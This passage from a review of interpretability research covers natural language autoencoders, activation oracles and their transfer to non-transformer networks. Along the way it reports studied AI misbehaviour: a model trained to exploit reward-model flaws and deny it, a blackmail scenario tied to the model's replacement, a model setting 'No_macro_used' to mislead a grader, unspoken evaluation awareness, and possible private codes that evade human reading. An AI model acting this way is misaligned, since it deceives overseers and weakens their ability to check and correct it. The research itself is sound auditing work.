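Training an oracle on the suspect model's own activations can make it worse at revealing what that model hides. Bersia and Gaintseva tested this with taboo models. In the clearest case, where the models had trained only on the word game, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret. A probe could still find the word in the activations of a same-secret oracle, so the information had reached the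 oracle but not its answer. A likely reason is that the word was present in the activations behind every training example but was never the right answer to a question, so the oracle learned to ignore it.

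## Natural language autoencoders: describing activations without labels

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes activations in ordinary words, like an activation oracle, but it needs neither a question from the auditor nor training examples with known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in May 2026. They train one language model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They judge the description by how close the rebuilt activation is to the original. Chalnev (2026) independently developed nearly the same method in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* and found that its outputs were often plausible but usually amounted to guesses about the surrounding text.

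An NLA doesn't need to be asked a question, which can be an advantage. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the NLA's descriptions for one such conversation, they found references to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka. This led them to look for faulty training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. With an oracle, someone would have had to think to ask whether the model represented the user as a Russian speaker.

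### From activation to text and back

The verbalizer is a copy of the model under study. It receives the activation h, multiplied by a constant, at a placeholder in its prompt and writes an explanation z, made up of four or five short passages. The reconstructor R is a second copy, cut off after the layer that h came from. It reads z and outputs a guess at h. Both models train to reduce the same error:

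loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖².

The researchers first rescale every activation to length one. They report results as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction.

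Training cannot start from plain copies of the model, because an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They fine-tuned the verbalizer to write these summaries from the snippets' final activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This warm start gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. The summaries are guesses from the text alone, so they may bias the verbalizer in ways that later training doesn't remove.

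After the warm start, the two models train together. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent, because its error varies smoothly with its weights. The verbalizer affects the error only through the words it writes, and the gradient can't pass back through the choice of a word, so it needs reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and each gets a reward of −‖h − R(z)‖². Training makes explanations with above-average rewards more likely. If three explanations have errors of 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25, the first becomes more likely and the third less likely. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

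### Could the two models share a private code?

The loss doesn't require explanations to be readable or true. Since the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, they could develop a code that people can't read. In some early runs without a warm start, the explanations turned into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. To discourage this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from how it wrote after the warm start.

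Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a code by paraphrasing explanations, shuffling their passages and translating them into French. These changes keep the meaning but should make reconstruction much worse if the reconstructor relies on particular words or their order. Each change lowered the FVE only a little, and the drop did not grow over training. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, got a similar result on a released NLA for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Rewording an explanation did only 2.1% as much damage as swapping in the explanation of a different activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still think that enough training would probably produce a code.

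The verbalizer could also succeed by copying the text the model had read. Explanations sometimes quote it, but they are too short to reproduce the longer passages used in training. The risk may grow if the verbalizer receives more activations. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave one version 12 neighbouring activations at once. On average, its explanations shared a run of 11.2 tokens with the source text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version.

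### Explanations that are informative and mostly unsupported

Readable explanations are often wrong in their details. For a text about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 NLA named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims about a text's theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The researchers therefore read explanations for recurring themes and try to confirm their findings with other methods.

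In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) had a judge model split explanations into single claims and check each one against the source text. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims. When they trained three NLAs with Anthropic's recipe, the share of such claims rose as reconstruction improved. The standard is strict, because a correct remark about what the model expects to come next may have no support in the text so far. The explanations were still informative, since a judge that saw only an explanation from one of the released NLAs could pick the text's real continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

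Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, offer a reason why both can be true. The reconstructor can rebuild an activation from any explanation that identifies it. Suppose an explanation makes two claims: that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the activation. The second, which is the one an auditor cares about, could then be false without reducing the verbalizer's reward.

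Denamganaï tested this idea by measuring which of two explanations gave a rebuilt activation closer to the real one. The NLA's explanation beat explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It beat copies of itself in which one claim had been made false only 60.2% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance with 35 conversations. Changing a single token rotated the rebuilt activation by about 1.6 degrees, while the rebuilt activation was already 22 degrees from the real one.

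The second result is weaker than it looks because Denamganaï treated the NLA's explanation as the true one. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of claims from the released NLA for the same Qwen model lacked support. Many of the edits may therefore have replaced one false claim with another, leaving the listener no true version to identify.

Two groups have tried to make explanations more accurate. One of them, Lek and colleagues, points out that the loss can fail to reward useful information. Suppose an activation could point up, down, left or right, and the explanation narrows this to left or right. The average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four directions, so the reconstructor's best single guess doesn't improve and the explanation is not rewarded. Their method, Flow-NLA, rewards explanations that help a model remove noise from a noisy copy of the activation. If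 the noisy copy could have come from either "right" or "up", an explanation that rules out "up" helps. On three models, this method kept much of the gain in information while slowing the growth of unsupported claims.

When Bazzani and Mossing had a judge reward true claims and penalise false ones throughout training, the verbalizer learned to be vague. Adding the reward only for a short final phase made checkable claims substantially more accurate, but the NLA became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had injected into the activations. The judge could check claims only against the text and its likely continuations, so the training did not directly reward true claims about the model's own reasoning.

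### Signs that a model suspects a test

Developers test models in staged situations, but a model that recognises a test may not behave as it would in real use. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, Claude learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail Kyle and gave reasons that didn't mention a test. But one of the NLA's explanations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

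To measure unspoken awareness of being evaluated, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated an explanation of the activation at each one. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if a grader model found a reference to being evaluated in any of the 50 explanations. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness, and on 7 of those 10 the model's output never did. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% on real conversations from claude.ai, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers. The method also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from coding work inside Anthropic, both about designing evaluations.

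These percentages are useful only for comparison. Because one explanation in 50 is enough to flag a transcript, an error rate of one in 1,000 explanations would by itself flag about 5% of transcripts. The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail scenario, the model mentioned a test in its output more often than the NLA detected one, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response that runs to thousands.

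Nobody can observe whether a model believes it is in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore made three comparisons in which the belief ought to be stronger on one side:

- *Tests and real use.* They compared transcripts from evaluations with transcripts from ordinary use. Measured awareness was generally higher on the evaluations.
- *Steering.* They took the difference in activations between a prompt telling the model that it was undergoing testing and a similar prompt that didn't. Adding this direction raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered it.
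- *Realistic prompts.* Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more like ordinary requests. A chemistry exam question, for instance, became a message from someone who had just made the compound. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

Šekrst and Geld object that the results would look the same if the activations encoded only that a prompt was artificial or formatted like a benchmark. Some of the explanations counted as showing awareness fit this reading. One included the phrase "consistent with swebench task format", which identifies the benchmark but doesn't show that the model thinks anyone is testing it. The steering experiment only partly answers the objection, since adding a direction for "testing" may make the explanation mention testing whatever the model believes. A developer would still want to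 know that a model recognises its benchmarks, but these measurements don't show whether this recognition changes its behaviour.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer an NLA to asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. The question may lead the model to work out something it had not considered while answering, and a deceptive model might lie. Training rewards the verbalizer for describing the activation, so it may be accurate even when the model it reads is dishonest. That advantage may not last if developers train models on the explanations. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that rewarding a model for harmless-looking explanations would encourage it to satisfy the reader.

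### Changing an answer by editing an explanation

An NLA can also turn edited text into a change in the model's activations, which allows a causal test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt with a formula that rewarded even numbers, and then asked it for a random *odd* integer. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd one. The NLA's explanations mentioned that even numbers earned a reward, so the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in them and computed

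Δ = R(edited explanation) − R(original explanation).

The researchers added a multiple of Δ to the model's activation at one token of the system prompt. The model then chose odd numbers much more often, and a random vector had less effect. The edit did not contain the answer, so the model must have used the new information about the reward to choose its number. An earlier experiment was less clear, because changing the planned rhyme of a couplet from "rabbit" to "mouse" might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely.

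How often Opus 4.6 gives even numbers depends strongly on the size of the reward in the formula, and the researchers could not reproduce the behaviour through Anthropic's public interface. Šekrst and Geld also suggest a weaker interpretation, that the model responds to Δ as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. If so, the experiment shows that the reconstructor can translate words into activations that affect the model. It gives less support to the verbalizer, because Δ might work just as well if the original explanation had been a lucky guess.

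### The hidden objective, without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the Claude model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in reward models and deny doing so. They trained an NLA on generic text, without any of the invented documents about those flaws. An auditing agent could then question the model and read explanations of its activations. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the explanations across the reply, and found that some described this as a known reward-model bias. These mentions were most common at the token that opens the assistant's turn.

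Anthropic reports that agents with the NLA but no training data found the hidden objective in 12% to 15% of runs. Agents with neither succeeded in less than 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools such as a sparse dictionary. The NLA is therefore a large improvement for an auditor without training data, though the agents using it still failed in at least 85% of runs. Agents that could search the pretraining data often found the invented documents almost immediately, and the NLA gave them no benefit. The NLA mainly helped agents recognise what the model's odd habits had in common, and did not help them find significantly more of those habits.

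Some of this may have come from the NLA's own weights rather than from the activations. Both parts of the NLA began as copies of the audited model, so they already held some knowledge of the invented documents. An activation that represented only "chocolate in a recipe" might have been enough for the verbalizer to produce the rest. This matters little for finding the objective, because the audited model had also learned whatever the copy learned from those documents. But it would mislead an auditor who wanted to know whether the audited model was representing reward models while it wrote that recipe.

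### What the explanations add to the transcript

An NLA's value depends on how much an auditor could learn from the transcript alone. Bazzani and Mossing tested this with Qwen3-8B on three things that a text can reveal indirectly: a blogger's age group, an essay writer's native language and the period in which a book was written. They asked Qwen about each one, showing it either the text or explanations of four to eight activations from the text. Qwen was more accurate with the explanations for almost all of the 32 ways of asking.

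This is good evidence of latent knowledge. Such cues help a model predict the next word, and Qwen evidently picked up more from them than it could report. Recovering the text from the activations cannot explain the result, because Qwen did worse when given the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model would have had less to gain from the NLA.

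Behaviour is harder to explain. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of unexpected behaviours, mostly from real users' prompts, and edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 answers when its parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". They then asked agents to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. The agents predicted no better with an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse dictionary than from the transcript alone. This held for two target models and three families of agent.

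The NLA's output usually mentioned the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but it hardly ever connected them. It explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing found something similar when they used explanations to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Accuracy stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method raised it much. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done under different conditions.

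The result bears on how Anthropic uses NLAs. Before releasing Claude Mythos Preview, for example, it used one to examine a case in which the model had broken a rule against macros and then set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The explanations described this as a way to mislead a grader. In a post about their paper, also titled *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), Karvonen and colleagues note that most such case studies don't compare the tool's findings with what someone could conclude from the transcript. A reader might well suspect deception from the variable's name. They advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive. They also caution that most of the behaviours they tested were simpler than those in Anthropic's audits, where the model may represent a concept such as concealment more clearly.

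### Layers, cost and the limits of words

A standard NLA reads one layer, and the choice of layer affects what it reveals. The NLA that revealed the hidden objective read a layer just before the middle of the model. Explanations from NLAs that read a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned the model's individual habits but never reward models. Similarly, for six taboo models, Bazzani and Mossing recovered the secret word more often from an earlier layer than from the one the NLA was trained on. Giving the NLA activations from 28 layers at once made it better at finding these words.

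Reading a whole transcript takes a lot of compute, because the verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training also takes a lot of compute. The reinforcement learning for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model took 16 H100 processors a day and a half. One way to reduce the compute needed for reading is to average the activations over a stretch of text and describe the average. Bazzani and Mossing found that this helped to detect made-up information that extended over several tokens, but made the taboo words harder to find, because they show up mainly at a single token.

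The method assumes that a copy of the model can learn to read the model's own activations, and that whatever matters in them can be put into words. The rise in FVE supports the first assumption, at least for the broad content of an activation. The second is less secure, partly because a short explanation has to leave things out. If a secret accounts for 0.5% of the variance in the activations, describing it perfectly raises the FVE by only 0.005, and the verbalizer may raise it more by describing the text in greater detail. This may be why some of the explanations that Bazzani and Mossing tested became better at revealing a book's period, or the method behind an answer to a maths problem, over roughly the first 100 training steps, then got worse even though reconstruction kept improving.

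Some information in activations may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a planted trigger that makes it misbehave. The model may be unable to describe the trigger, although other methods can detect it in the activations. A verbalizer that started as a copy of that model might have the same difficulty, and they are uncertain whether an NLA would find the trigger.

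## Do the methods carry over to networks that are not transformers?

Nearly all the evidence for these methods comes from transformers. It is much easier for a method to produce an output on any architecture than to give right answers on any architecture. A linear probe, for example, returns a score for any list of numbers.

### What each method needs from a network

| Method | What it needs | Possible obstacle |
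|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | Text in and text out | An image generator cannot answer questions |
| Prefilled replies | A model that writes from left to right | A model that revises its whole reply may overwrite the opening |
| Internal coherence maximisation | Probabilities for "True" and "False" | Networks that produce images or moves have no such output |
| Probes, contrast-consistent search, sparse dictionaries | One vector per token, always from the same place | A model may compute many vectors for the same token |
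| Logit lens | Layers that add to a running total in a form the output step can read | Early layers may hold something other than a prediction |
| Patchscopes | A layer whose vectors a researcher can replace | The replacement may change which parts of the network run next |
| Activation oracles, natural language autoencoders | A reader, usually a copy of the model | A copy of a model that cannot write is no use as a reader |

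The obstacle to patching already affects many current language models. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each activation to a few of many small networks, called experts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that patching an activation may change which experts later layers use, so a researcher cannot easily tell whether an effect came from the patched information or from the change in experts.

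The model that reads activations doesn't have to be a copy of the model that produced them. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains an adapter, a small network that converts one model's activations into input that another model can read. With an adapter, a Qwen reader described Llama's activations almost as well as a Llama reader did, scoring 0.274 against 0.286 for overlap with the reference answers, where 1 is a perfect match. This is progress on reading across model families, which earlier verbalizers could not do, but each model and layer needs its own adapter, and all the models were transformers. The questions were also about the text the model had read, so a reader could answer them just by recovering that text.

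### The quirky models again, without attention

A transformer can use attention to look back at every earlier token. A recurrent network keeps a summary of fixed size, called its state, and updates it at each token. In Mamba, a recurrent language model, the update is roughly

sₜ = A(xₜ) ∘ sₜ₋₁ + B(xₜ),

where xₜ is the current input, A determines how much of each number in the old state to keep, B is what the network adds, and ∘ multiplies the lists number by number. Mamba and RWKV, another recurrent design, still have a residual stream with one activation per token at each layer, so researchers can apply ordinary probes to them unchanged.

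Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, repeated the experiment with Alice and Bob on Mamba 2.8b. For comparison they used BTLM-3b, a transformer of similar size that had trained on the same text. They fine-tuned each model on eleven tasks separately, again with systematic errors only when the prompt mentioned Bob. The table gives each probe's AUROC on Bob's hard questions, averaged over the tasks:

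| Probe | Training prompts | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Alice, easy | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Difference in means | Alice, easy | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Alice, easy | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice, easy | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| CCS | Alice, easy | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| PCA on contrast pairs | Alice, easy | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| CCS | Everything | 0.54 | 0.54 |
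| PCA on contrast pairs | Everything | 0.69 | 0.66 |

(The paper's own summary lists 0.52 for the transformer with logistic regression on contrast pairs, but the scores on the eleven tasks average 0.71.)

The probes did at least as well on Mamba as on the transformer, but with only one model of each kind, a gap of a few points is weak evidence that recurrent networks are easier to probe. Results also varied widely between tasks. On addition, Mamba's own answers to Bob's hard questions had an AUROC of 0.31, while the difference-in-means probe scored 0.73, so the probe recovered a good deal of information that the output contradicted. On squaring, every probe was close to chance, although Mamba itself scored 0.77 when the prompt mentioned Alice. The probes also failed on squaring in the transformer.

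The alarm based on Mahalanobis distance worked slightly less well on Mamba. Its AUROC for distinguishing Bob's hard questions from Alice's was 0.76 to 0.82, depending on the probe, compared with 0.81 to 0.85 on the transformer.

CCS is the clearest example of a method that runs on a new architecture but gives inaccurate answers there. When Paulo and colleagues trained it on prompts from both characters, it ran unchanged on Mamba's activations but scored 0.54. The activations did contain the information, since PCA scored 0.69 on the same model and the best probe with labels scored 0.78. CCS did equally badly on the transformer, and any yes/no property can satisfy its loss, whatever the architecture.

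### Reading predictions layer by layer

Paulo and colleagues also tested the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a small correction for each layer. The tuned lens replaces an activation h with A·h + b before applying the model's output step, with A and b trained so that the prediction matches the model's final one. They trained tuned lenses for three sizes of Mamba and for a 3-billion-parameter RWKV. As in transformers, the predictions improved steadily from layer to layer, and were better than the logit lens's at every layer.

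Mamba uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens, so in its earliest layers both lenses return the word the model has just read. If an auditor finds "gold" in those layers, it may only be there because it was in the prompt.

The probes in these experiments read only the residual stream, not the state, which carries information from one token to the next and sets these networks apart from transformers. The state clearly holds usable information. In one test on RWKV, Paulo and colleagues took the difference between the states after "Use French" and "Write in English" and added half of it to the state just before the reply, and the model replied in French. Paulo and colleagues suggested trying to extract latent knowledge from the state, but in November 2026 *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed how recurrent models store and update information in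 their state as a question that work on transformers had not addressed.

### Do dictionaries find the same features?

If two architectures represent text in similar ways, lessons about one are more likely to hold for the other. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of a small Mamba and of Pythia-160M, a transformer of similar size with the same training data. They ran both models on a million tokens and looked for each Pythia feature's closest match in Mamba:

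ρᵢ = the highest correlation between the activity of Pythia feature i and that of any Mamba feature.

The average was 0.74 between Pythia and Mamba, compared with 0.76 between two Pythia models trained from different random starts and 0.81 between two dictionaries trained on the same Pythia model. Changing the architecture therefore reduced the match only slightly more than changing the random start did. Individual neurons, in contrast, barely matched between Pythia and Mamba.

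The closest matches, with a correlation near 1, are mostly features that respond to single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending, so they are the least interesting for an auditor. More complex features, which would presumably include one for "this statement is false", usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. In the same study, Mamba often wrote information about a token into its state one position late, while processing the next token, so anyone reading the state would have to allow for the delay.

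### Models that revise a whole text at once

Mamba and RWKV are the only language models in this section that don't use standard attention. The others use transformer layers, but in an unusual way. A diffusion language model starts from masked or random tokens and revises the whole passage over many steps. Each token has a different activation at every step, so an auditor has to choose a step as well as a layer and a position.

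In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two diffusion language models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, with separate autoencoders for masked positions and for positions already filled in. To steer a model with a feature, they added the feature's direction at every revision step. At the last layer they tested in Dream, this scored up to 0.38 on a combined measure of fluency and how well the text expressed the concept, compared with −0.02 for a similar ordinary model. This doesn't show that the features are more accurate, because adding a direction 30 times may simply work better than adding it once in a single pass. Neither model had been given a secret to hide, so the study didn't test whether the autoencoders could find one.

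Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma gives a better test of reading hidden information. Between steps, it passes on its current draft and, for each position, a vector that people cannot read directly. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) measured the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable state. This chain can be up to 28.6 times as long as in the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if the vectors count as unreadable, but is 1.1 times as long if they count as readable.

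The vectors turn out to be fairly readable, because of how the model computes them:

s = Σ p(token) · e(token),

where p is the probability that the model currently gives a token and e is that token's input vector. Engels and colleagues kept only the tokens with a probability above 3% and removed what the rest contributed. The model did as well as before on tests of maths, science and programming. Even in the first steps, over 85% of the remaining tokens were the word that finally appeared there, a word from a nearby position, or something similar to one of these.

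One case study comes close to showing latent knowledge. DiffusionGemma had to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, and to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. When it succeeded, it often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the next terms, and only then replaced it. The 3 therefore appeared in the intermediate drafts but not in the final text. Engels and colleagues warn that future models may be much harder to read. DiffusionGemma's design pulls its vectors towards those of ordinary words, but other designs might not.

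### Models that reason in vectors

Coconut and CODI train a language model to reason without writing. At each step, the model feeds its last activation back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, applied the logit lens to these hidden steps. In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top tokens for three of the steps were 30, 40 and 70, the two subtotals and the answer.

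Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested four small models and found a complete correct solution among the top ten tokens for 65% to 93% of the arithmetic problems that a model got right. The best of five solutions borrowed from other problems turned up 2% to 8% of the time. The search could more easily find a match because it could take numbers from the question as well as from the thoughts. Without the numbers from the question, the figure for correct solutions fell to between 8% and 17% for three of the four models. All four had also learned from written solutions, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe expect the logit lens to do worse on a model that learned to reason in vectors from the start.

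On logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answer when researchers removed all of their thoughts. This undermines an earlier interpretation of these thoughts, which came from decoding them on puzzles about finding a path through a network of categories. There, the model appeared to consider several routes at once before settling on the right one.

Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found the same pattern in a control model that feeds nothing back and has fixed, learned tokens in place of the thoughts. They then removed the thoughts from Coconut, the control and CODI:

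| Model | Path puzzles | Without thoughts | Arithmetic | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Control | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

On the task where the decoded search looked convincing, deleting it made no difference. The thoughts did matter on arithmetic, but how much could be decoded from them was a poor predictor of how much they mattered. The control's thoughts matched steps of the correct solution more often than CODI's did, yet removing them lowered the control's score by only 5 points, compared with 16 for CODI. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) examines the same issue in chess and argues that the weights matter more than the hidden scratchpad.

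### Images

Probes worked on image networks before transformers existed. Paulo and colleagues credit part of the idea for the tuned lens to a 2016 study that read intermediate predictions from convolutional image classifiers, which slide small filters across a picture. Nobody had trained those classifiers to hide anything, so the study did not test whether latent knowledge can be extracted.

Researchers applied verbalizers to image generators only recently, and had to adapt them more. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) built an activation oracle for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which turns noise into a picture over 28 steps. The generator cannot write, so they used a Llama model to read its activations. A convolutional network first compressed the generator's many image vectors into 64 for Llama. They also trained a separate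 oracle for each of the three steps they studied.

Some of the questions were about details that the prompt left open, such as what colour the letter would be for the prompt "capital letter a". At all three steps, the oracle answered more accurately than a vision model given the unfinished picture, with the largest lead at step 6. The comparison favours the oracle because the vision model was a standard one, while the oracle had trained on about 2.5 million questions about this generator's pictures. But the oracle did poorly without activations or with activations from the wrong picture, so it was not just guessing from the question.

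The researchers also used the oracle to change pictures, adjusting the generator until the oracle gave the answer they wanted, such as "pencil" for the medium. When they allowed only small changes to the picture, the method produced the intended attribute 41% of the time, compared with 16% when the vision model guided the adjustment. The oracle must therefore have picked up something that affects the final picture.

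The oracle's accuracy on colours and textures rose a lot between step 6 and step 21. This may be because the generator settles those details late, but Yamamoto and colleagues point out that the oracle could equally have failed to read information that was already there at the early step.
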